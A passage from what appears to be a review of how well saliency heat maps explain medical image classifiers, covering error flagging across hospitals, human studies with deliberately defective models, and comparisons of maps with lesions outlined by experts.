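The pattern may not carry over to other networks or to medical images. Bertoin and colleagues found less narrowing in a vision transformer, and SGDrop did not significantly improve ResNet50 on ImageNet. On a chest X-ray, a small bright area may be correct if the disease is a small nodule. Width could still help compare stages of one training run, but there is no established width at which a hospital should reject a classifier.

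### Whether a map can flag a single error

In practice, a reader sees a heat map beside one prediction and wants to know whether that prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the map can help answer this. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 76,491 NIH X-rays. The test images were 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per X-ray. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images.

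Both networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi. The cut-offs tuned on NIH images worked much worse. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected 0.8% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. A heat map can't show this failure because the cut-off isn't part of the image.

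To measure how plausible each map was, Chapagai and colleagues computed its enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the total score, the enrichment $E$ is 1.6. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1. They compared enrichment with two signals of the network's confidence. The margin is the distance between the network's output and the cut-off, and mirror agreement is how little the probability changes when the X-ray is flipped.

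The researchers specified three hypotheses in advance. The first was that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. For DenseNet-121, this held for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. For the transformer, concentration fell for some findings and rose for others. A change in the maps can therefore show that the images come from a different hospital, but not that the predictions have become less reliable.

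When a network flagged a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and hospital. The second hypothesis was that correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones, and the third was that enrichment would help detect errors when combined with confidence. The table gives the AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. The combined scores use weights fitted on NIH patients excluded from the evaluation.

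| Network and hospital | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | Both, plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

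Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but adding enrichment barely improved error detection. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any hospital. In Hanoi, adding enrichment made error detection worse for DenseNet-121. The combined score gave enrichment a negative weight because, at the NIH, more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany wrong flags once confidence was taken into account. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps tended to accompany correct flags, so the weight had the wrong sign.

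Chapagai and colleagues made LIME and SHAP maps for a subset of the X-rays, and these maps changed direction in the same way between the two hospitals. Refitting the weights with labels from Hanoi corrected the sign but did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. At the NIH, DenseNet-121's median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.51 for collapsed lungs. Most heart flags could be wrong at one hospital and right at another, with the reverse true of lung flags. High enrichment would then be associated with errors at the first hospital and with correct flags at the second, even if it didn't help predict errors within either finding. The results for single findings fit this account. DenseNet-121's enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital, while the margin beat it in 14.

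In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. The share fell to 42.1% among the half of flags with the largest margin, but only to 50.3% among the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, choosing the half with the highest enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Contrary to expectation, DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives, probably because many missed findings had evidence just below the cut-off. Enrichment was therefore informative about missed findings, but the margin already captured most of that information. With local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four tests outside the NIH, but those labels would probably be more useful for resetting the cut-offs.

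The maps failed to flag errors even though they passed a weight randomisation test. After Chapagai and colleagues randomised the output layer, the average correlation with the original Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. For DenseNet-121, the mathematics helps to explain how both results can hold. Before negative values are removed, its Grad-CAM map has the same form as CheXNet's, and its cells add up to

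$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, $z_c$ is the score for finding $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image, so it is not a second opinion on the score. A confident false positive has strong evidence somewhere, and in these X-rays that evidence was usually in the chest, just as it was for true positives.

However, enrichment is a coarse measure because the chest region includes both lungs and the heart. A map that highlighted a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung could still score well. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so there were few obviously misplaced maps to catch. Chapagai and colleagues also measured the maps by computer instead of asking people to spot the errors. A radiologist might notice a wrong location inside the lung that enrichment misses.

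### Why an overfitted model is a weaker control

These failing classifiers could serve as controls, but first the experimenter needs to know what they have learned. The test set for enlarged hearts shows why. Suppose a network puts every PadChest patient above every NIH patient, and has an AUC of $a$ when it compares patients from the same source. In the test set, 10% of the patients with enlarged hearts and 90% of the healthy ones come from PadChest, so its overall AUC is

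$$0.1 \times 0.1 + (0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1)\,a = 0.01 + 0.18a.$$

This gives 0.10 if the network cannot detect enlarged hearts at all, and only 0.19 if it detects them perfectly within each source. The ordinary network reached 0.70, so it must have learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut. If its maps highlight the heart, they may well be faithful.

The AUC of 0.20 under the view shift is harder to interpret. If the healthy X-rays there also had the opposite proportions, a network that sorted by view first and detected pneumonia almost perfectly within each view would score about 0.19, and a network that could not detect pneumonia at all but told the two views apart with an AUC of 0.875 would score 0.20. Computing the AUC separately for each view would distinguish the two networks, and anyone using such a network as a control should report those AUCs.

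The same uncertainty affects a network that has overfitted without an obvious shortcut, because it may still partly recognise the disease despite poor results on new patients. A network that has memorised shuffled labels cannot recognise the disease at all, so it is the stronger control.

An overfitted control is still closer to the clinical question, because hospitals buy classifiers trained on true labels. A control trained on fewer patients should learn fewer real signs of disease, and its AUC on new patients, without the shortcut, measures how much it learned. The closer that AUC is to 0.5, the more a matching map weakens the case for treating the map as evidence of real learning.

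## Defective models and wrong explanations shown to human judges

Chapagai and colleagues did not ask people to judge their maps. Other researchers have tested what people notice by showing them explanations from models with known defects, or explanations with known errors.

### Two early tests of trust

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

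The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it was using. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again.

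| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only on their second attempt. Some of them might have worked it out without the maps, but no group looked at the photographs twice without maps to test this. The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so students who distrusted every classifier after seeing its maps would have counted as successes.

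Ribeiro and colleagues compared two text classifiers that sorted messages into Christianity and atheism. One scored higher on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw the words each classifier relied on were good at choosing the one that did better on the new pages. It is probably easier to see that the word "Posting" is irrelevant to atheism than that a bright patch on an X-ray is irrelevant to pneumonia.

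*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison with images. Crowd workers saw one map from AlexNet and one from VGG-16, which was known to be more reliable, and rated which network seemed more reliable. The scale ran from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. Both networks had classified all the images correctly, so workers could not use the predicted labels to tell which was more reliable. The mean score was +1.00 with guided backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

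The first of these scores is surprising, because guided backpropagation maps hardly change when random numbers replace the trained weights. In another task, workers had to say which of two objects in a photograph a map was meant to explain. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 50% for guessing. So workers preferred the better network based on maps that did not show them which object it had recognised.

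Workers may have chosen VGG-16 simply because its visualizations looked sharper. Its filters are smaller than AlexNet's, which could produce crisper edges whatever the weights. Repeating the comparison with random weights in both networks would test this. If workers still chose VGG-16, their ratings would reflect its architecture rather than what it had learned.

### Planted defects and predicted labels

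In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted defects in the training data, weights and test images. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience of machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with its predicted breed and a heat map, and rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

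The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. There were five versions of the model or its images:

| Condition | How it was made |
|---|---|
| Normal | A ResNet-50 trained on ten breeds |
| Random labels | The same architecture trained on randomised labels |
| Random top layer | Random weights in the last layer |
| Shortcut | A fixed background for each breed, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees |
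| Unfamiliar breeds | The normal model applied to breeds it had not been trained on |

Participants firmly rejected the random-label model, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. (The paper gives SmoothGrad the median of 2, which is probably a mix-up, because its mean was 1.31 and a median of 2 would require a mean of at least 1.5.) But participants overwhelmingly cited the predicted breeds, not the maps, as their reason.

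The predicted breeds made this decision easy. With ten breeds, a network trained on random labels is wrong about 90% of the time, so at least three of the four photographs would have a wrong breed in about 95% of cases. Showing photographs from the training set would not hide the errors, because a network that had memorised them would repeat the wrong breeds from its training labels. The random top layer and the unfamiliar breeds also produced obviously wrong answers. To test whether people can recognise a memorising model from its maps, the experimenter has to hide the predictions or use only images that the model classifies correctly.

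The shortcut condition is more informative. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so most of the predicted breeds should have been right. The mean ratings were:

| Map | Normal model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that participants failed to identify defective models from the maps seems too harsh for this condition. With two of the three methods, ratings dropped by at least 1.5 points, and most participants said the maps had not highlighted what they expected. Still, some would have recommended the defective model for sale, and with integrated gradients participants rated it slightly above the normal one.

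No group rated the models without seeing maps, so the odd backgrounds alone may have made raters suspicious. But that would not explain why the ratings differed between methods.

A computer comparison in the same paper suggests why other defects are hard to see. The researchers changed a training image's correct label to a wrong one and retrained the network. For every method they tested, the maps of that image before and after retraining had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. In another test, they compared explanations of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of almost zero, so two maps can look alike even if they rank the pixels quite differently.

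The participants could also recognise dogs. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predicted labels in a task they know little about. A doctor who finds an X-ray hard to read can't easily tell whether the predicted label is wrong, so may depend more on the map.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a shortcut that nobody has told them about. They trained models to rely on one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal $c$ that accompanied class $j$ in training, they calculated

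$$P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with } c \text{ added} \;\big|\; \text{model does not predict } j \text{ without } c\big).$$

Suppose a model assigns 100 hand X-rays to older age groups. If adding the tag changes 90 of these predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

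In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that was told about possible shortcuts or a group that was not. The study compared four kinds of display:

- SmoothGrad heat maps
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes
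- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction
- predictions with no explanation

None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect that a model relied on a shortcut. In the informed group, which knew what to look for, only TCAV helped, and only with visible shortcuts. SmoothGrad maps did not help either group.

A shortcut is easier to detect when someone already suspects it. A map can highlight a hospital tag only if the X-ray has one. Someone who suspects the tag can choose X-rays that contain it and ask for maps of the class it accompanies, while someone who doesn't will mostly look at ordinary X-rays. If 1% of X-rays have the tag, a person who inspects 20 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one. The researchers simulated this situation by comparing maps from shortcut and normal models on images without the signal. The maps did not differ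 clearly enough to reveal the shortcut conclusively.

If the tag appears, the viewer still has to recognise it as the problem among everything else the map highlights. Some shortcuts, such as a blurred background, are hard to recognise. The maps can also cause false alarms by highlighting a signal the model does not use. For example, integrated gradients might highlight a bright tag because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

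Heat maps are easiest to interpret when the viewer already knows about the tag, but they are also least necessary then, because the viewer can add the tag to other images and count how many predictions change. This is a better test because it measures the tag's effect directly.

This helps reconcile the 2022 results with those of the wolf and husky experiment. Nobody told the students about the snow, but both of the classifier's errors pointed to it, and 12 students had named it before they saw a map. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the ten photographs to include those errors, but a hospital that doesn't know its classifier's shortcut can't choose examples to reveal it.

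A warning may also make people more suspicious of all models. Suppose unwarned participants reject 40% of defective models and 20% of normal ones, while warned participants reject 80% and 60%. The warned group catches twice as many defective models, but the gap between the rejection rates for defective and normal models is 20 percentage points in both groups. Any study of warnings therefore needs to include normal models.

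*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation and suggests, more optimistically, that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But even when the score shows a difference between two models' explanations, a person looking at just one of those explanations might not notice the fault.

### Biased advice in hospital cases

The participants in the dog studies were not medical experts, and their wrong decisions did not affect patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians patient descriptions and AI predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to MDedge, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, and each viewed nine cases.

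Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher than at baseline with a standard model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3% with a systematically biased model, and adding explanations did not offset the harm, even though they marked the irrelevant evidence the model used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

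To benefit from such a map, a clinician would have to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and give the prediction less weight. The accuracy figures can't show which of these steps failed. It would have helped to ask the clinicians what the model had based its prediction on, as Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students.

### When the advice and the explanation disagree

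Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, separated errors in a model's advice from errors in its explanation. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: advice only, advice with a Grad-CAM map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier supplied all the advice. The classifier suggested one finding per X-ray, and the researchers chose the cases so that 70% of its suggestions were right.

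Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers divided the explanations at the median and named the four possible combinations:

| | Explanation in the less correct half | Explanation in the more correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four arms. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the advice was wrong but its written explanation was in the more correct half of explanations, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than with no explanation.

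Part of the reason is that participants agreed more often with any advice that came with text (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other arms). This helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heat maps.

The quality of the heat maps made more difference to the participants' decisions. In the misleading and confusing cases, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy with both map and text was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with a map alone, which implies that a map alone improved accuracy by only about 1.8 points. Clinicians can therefore learn something from a bad map, but bad maps also make them reject correct advice.

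Suppose a classifier uses a shortcut, correctly detecting a collapsed lung from the chest drain, and its map faithfully highlights the drain. The map would probably be confusing in this study's terms, since it could lead a clinician to reject a correct diagnosis. A study that measures only diagnostic accuracy would count the map as harmful, even though it would also expose a serious defect in the classifier.

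Participants' preferences were a poor guide to usefulness. Only 6.7% ranked heat maps first. On average, text was the most popular format, even though it led more people to accept wrong advice. Participants also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were the same.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, which tested six radiologists on 36 lung nodules. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the nodules. The radiologists saw each prediction alone, with scores for features such as the nodule's margin, or with both scores and example images. The full explanation improved their accuracy when the prediction was right and lowered it when the prediction was wrong. Their confidence in wrong predictions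 also tended to rise with more explanation. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were so few radiologists and only 12 nodules per format, but their direction agrees with the larger study.

### Altered X-rays

In all of these studies, an attentive viewer could in principle have seen that something was wrong. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered X-rays in ways that are much harder to see and measured how closely changes in the heat map followed changes in the prediction. On a collection of 191,229 chest X-rays, the highest correlation among seven saliency methods was 0.25 on the sensitivity test and 0.12 on the robustness test. With a commercial prototype, they lowered the AUC by 8.6% without affecting the heat maps.

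Two radiologists then examined 270 pairs of chest X-rays and tried to identify the altered images. They were right less than 44.8% of the time. If each pair contained one altered image and the radiologists had to choose, they did no better than guessing.

The reader study shows that radiologists would have seen no warning in the X-ray itself. It had no separate arms and did not test whether they can recognise a defective model from its maps. If the map also stays the same while the prediction gets worse, neither picture gives the reader a reason to doubt the prediction.

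### Rejecting a model that is right

People can also make the opposite mistake and lose confidence in a good model because of its explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. Each estimated fetal age in each of 65 ultrasound images of the head, without taking measurements. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, waiting at least 24 hours between stages. The explanations used heat maps and boxes to match parts of the scan with parts of training images.

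| Stage | Mean error | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 23.5 days | 35% |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% |
| Estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |

The model's estimates reduced the error substantially (Cohen's $d$, the difference in standard deviations, was 1.47). The further improvement with explanations was small ($d$ = 0.26) and not statistically significant. The researchers compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, although the participants were the same. A paired calculation from the ten published changes gives a mean improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7. Explanations always came last, so practice could also account for some of the improvement.

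All the explanations came from one model that was not deliberately defective. The study could still measure whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately, by comparing its error with the error of each clinician's first estimate. If the true age is 200 days and a clinician first estimates 180, moving towards a model estimate of 194 counts as appropriate reliance, while moving towards an estimate of 150 counts as over-reliance. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

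The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, error fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Those who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more ($r$ = −0.74 between this rating and the change in error). None of the characteristics recorded beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out a link.

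The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by relying on it more. One clinician agreed with 97% of its estimates before seeing explanations. The explanations made this clinician "lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stop looking at its predictions. Agreement fell to 69%, and the clinician's average error rose by 4.4 days.

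## Heat maps scored against lesions marked by experts

The clinicians in the fetal-age study reacted to the same explanations in very different ways. Researchers can keep such reactions out of the measurement by having experts outline the lesion on the plain image, without seeing the heat map. A computer then compares the outline with the map. This way, the map's colours and the reputation of its method can't influence the experts. The comparison still measures plausibility, though, because the outline shows where the expert sees disease rather than what the network used.

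### Overlap and hits

The usual overlap score is the ratio that Viviano and colleagues used, known as intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the area that the map marks and $B$ is the area inside the expert's outline,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A heat map has a value at every pixel, so to measure its overlap with an expert's outline of a lesion, the experimenter has to choose a cut-off above which a pixel counts as marked. The hit rate needs no cut-off because it is the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

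Suppose an X-ray consists of 100 equal squares and the expert outlines 6 of them:

| Map | Squares marked | Of these, inside the outline | IoU | Brightest square | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12 | 4 | 4/14 = 0.29 | Inside | Yes |
| Close fit | 6 | 5 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Outside | No |
| Single square | 1 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | Inside | Yes |

The hit score and IoU can disagree completely. A hit is enough if the map only has to direct a reader to the right place, while IoU also measures how well the map matches the lesion's size and shape.

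### Chest X-rays

Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar led a 2022 study of seven saliency methods on ten chest X-ray findings. The researchers tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4), and Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion on DenseNet-121 only. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, the heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists.

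The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew their own outlines and chose the most representative point for each finding. Their agreement with the reference was the human benchmark. These three knew which findings were present, so the main comparison left out X-rays the network had misclassified.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination. Compared with the benchmark radiologists, it did as follows:

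| | Overlap (IoU) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Findings on which the maps were significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which the maps were significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |

The maps had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, the maps' IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. Since IoU can't exceed 1, the radiologists' score must have been about 0.44 or less. The two groups of doctors evidently disagreed about where consolidation begins and ends, so the radiologists' score was easy to exceed.

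Support devices, such as chest tubes and pacemakers, are an example of how little a low score can tell us about the network. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. Low resolution alone could explain much of this. The Grad-CAM maps were grids of 14 by 14 cells, stretched to X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide. If a tube is 20 pixels wide and the map marks only the column of cells that contains it, the IoU is 20/143, or 0.14.

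Saporta and colleagues found that overlap was lower for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. Some of the effect of size would appear even with meaningless maps. A random map that marks 20% of the image has an expected IoU of about 0.11 with a lesion filling 20% of the image, and about 0.01 with a lesion filling 1%. But the gap between the maps and the radiologists was also larger for small findings, which is better evidence that the maps are too coarse for findings of that size.

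Overlap rose with the network's confidence for every finding, and the rank correlation over all findings was 0.285. The correlation was highest for pneumothorax, at 0.734, but there were very few positive cases. The researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network is confident that a finding is present. Their calculation may exaggerate the link between overlap and confidence, because it blanked any map whose predicted probability fell below a chosen level. A patient with the disease but a low predicted probability would then get an overlap of zero whatever the original map showed. Hits, which they analysed without blanking maps, rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

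The results can't show whether the networks or the saliency methods were at fault, because a low score can come from a faithful map of a network that uses the wrong region or from a faulty map of a network that uses the right one. In the second case, a hospital might reject a sound classifier because of its heat maps.

### Outlines used as heat maps

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, used the experts' outlines in a second way that helps with this problem. They trained some networks to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, and others to detect active macular degeneration, in which fluid collects in the retina, in cross-sectional scans. For each disease, they averaged the maps of five networks with the same architecture and compared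 14 saliency methods on ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

Ayhan and colleagues first used a form of the Dice score to measure how well each heat map matched the experts' outlines, on 81 photographs and 52 scans that the networks had classified correctly. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were best on the photographs. On the scans, guided backpropagation did about as well as five forms of LRP and a related method, and better than SmoothGrad. These are best-case results, because the team used the same outlines to tune how much of the image each method highlighted and to score the maps.

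The second test removed patches in the order given by a saliency map, as in the breast MRI study, but replaced them with random noise. It measured how far the network's score for disease fell compared with removing patches in a random order. Another run used the expert's outline in place of the saliency map, replacing the patches with the most outlined pixels first. This run shows whether the network relies on the lesions that the expert marked. If a saliency map lowers the score further than the outline does, the network is probably using something outside the outline.

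On the photographs, replacing patches with noise in the order given by the experts' outlines lowered the score about as much as using the order given by guided backpropagation, the best method. SmoothGrad came last of the 14 methods, although it had been among the two best for overlap. So a map can match the lesions well and still be a poor guide to which parts of the image affect the network's output. However, the comparison used images in which noise had replaced 40 of the 64 patches, so it is weak evidence about which small lesions mattered.

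The scans had much smaller patches, and the main comparison came after noise had replaced about 6% of them. At first, the score fell at a similar rate whether patches were replaced in the order given by the expert's outlines or by the saliency maps. The curve for the outlines then flattened, while the score kept falling with the maps. The flattening is partly due to the method, because once no outlined pixels remain, the other patches are replaced in random order. The continued fall with the maps is more informative. The maps also highlighted the fovea, the centre of the retina, which the expert had not outlined. Fluid changes the shape of the fovea, so Ayhan and colleagues consider it a medically plausible sign. If the model does use the fovea, a map that faithfully shows this will overlap less with the expert's outlines.

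A faithful map can also score badly because the network needs only some of the lesions. The retinopathy networks only had to detect whether any disease was present, and their maps often showed small lesions but barely marked large haemorrhages. If an expert outlines ten lesions of equal size and the network uses three, a perfect map of those three has an IoU of 0.30.

The good results for guided backpropagation need a control. On large pockets of fluid, the maps typically marked the border and left the middle empty. Ayhan and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise fluid by its border. They may be right, but guided backpropagation also highlights borders when a network's weights are random. All 30 networks in the study were trained. Scoring maps from a random-weight network against the same outlines would show how much of the overlap comes from edges alone.

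### Larger networks

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026) tested whether larger networks produce better-placed maps, as they might if they relied on more meaningful features. The study applied five explanation methods to each of 11 ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers, which had between 6.9 million and 302.8 million weights.

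The study used two scores. The first, relevance rank accuracy, takes as many of the map's highest-scoring pixels as there are pixels in the expert's outline of the lesion and measures the share that fall inside it. The largest network in its family scored highest in 11 of 90 comparisons of network size. Smaller networks did as well or better in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were very small. Pretraining didn't consistently help either. Pretrained networks did better in 15 of 60 comparisons, and networks trained from scratch did at least as well in another 15.

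These results are hard to interpret without the score of a meaningless map. A random map's expected accuracy equals the share of the image inside the outline, which gives the following comparison:

| Images | Random map | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with COVID-19 infection | 0.18 | 0.195 | 0.377 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.458 |
| X-rays with pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.033 |

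Each average is for one combination of network and method. Many are close to the average for a random map, especially for pneumothorax, although the networks detected it with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.87. If maps from both a small and a large network are barely better than random, comparing them is little help in judging whether size improves explanations. The study does show that a network can classify images well without producing well-placed maps.

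The second score also checks whether negative evidence lies outside the outline. For the gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP (a relative of integrated gradients), every average was within 0.005 of the 0.5 expected from a random map. The paper gives Grad-CAM a baseline of zero because Grad-CAM maps contain only positive values. That baseline is too low, since a uniform positive map would score half the fraction of the image inside the outline, or about 0.15 for the cats and dogs. Grad-CAM's scores on those photographs, 0.155 to 0.225, are much less impressive against 0.15 than against zero.

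### Targets with a known location

Outlines would be a better test of faithfulness if the experimenter knew that the network had to use the outlined region. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tried to ensure this by changing what the network predicts, not the images. They used brain scans from about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

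The sizes of brain structures are normally related, so a network could estimate hippocampal volume from the rest of the brain. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues took many measurements of other structures, found the main patterns in how they varied together, and subtracted the part of the hippocampal volume that those patterns predicted. The network then had to predict the remainder. They did the same for nine other measurements of brain structures.

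As a check, they blanked out the target structure and trained new networks on the altered scans. For nine of the ten targets, these networks explained between 0 and 4% of the variance ($R^2$ of 0 to 0.04). For the brain stem, $R^2$ was 0.31, compared with 0.77 for whole scans, so a map for that target could reasonably mark other regions.

SmoothGrad located the targets consistently well. Grad-CAM often missed them, and LRP marked large areas outside them, especially near sharp changes in brightness such as the edges of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. With ordinary photographs and object outlines, LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the methods having been designed around photographs. Another possible reason is that objects in photographs are often central and have sharp edges, which would help any map that favours those features.

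They argue that because the target depends only on its own structure, anything a map marks elsewhere must be the method's error. The blanking test doesn't quite prove this. Call the measured volume $h$, the part predicted from the rest of the brain $g$, and the corrected target $c = h - g$. If $g$ and $c$ vary independently and by the same amount, the best possible linear predictions are:

| Information available to the network | Share of variance in $c$ explained |
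|---|---|
| Rest of the brain only ($g$) | 0% |
| Target structure only ($h$) | 50% |
| Both | 100% |

The rest of the brain has no predictive value by itself, but including it along with the target doubles the network's accuracy. A faithful map of the best network would mark both the target and the surrounding brain. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their supplement, but maintain that medical explanations should put the directly relevant region first. That preference is reasonable for a display, but it is a standard of plausibility, not faithfulness. LRP might have assigned some relevance to the ventricles because the network used them to estimate overall brain shrinkage. Training a network with everything except the target blanked out would show how much the surrounding brain helps.

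### Finding the cause of a score

When a heat map overlaps little with the lesion an expert outlined, a useful first check is to cover the lesion in the image. If the network's score falls sharply even though the map did not highlight the lesion, the map has missed something important. If the score hardly changes, the network may be relying on another feature, which the map may have marked correctly.

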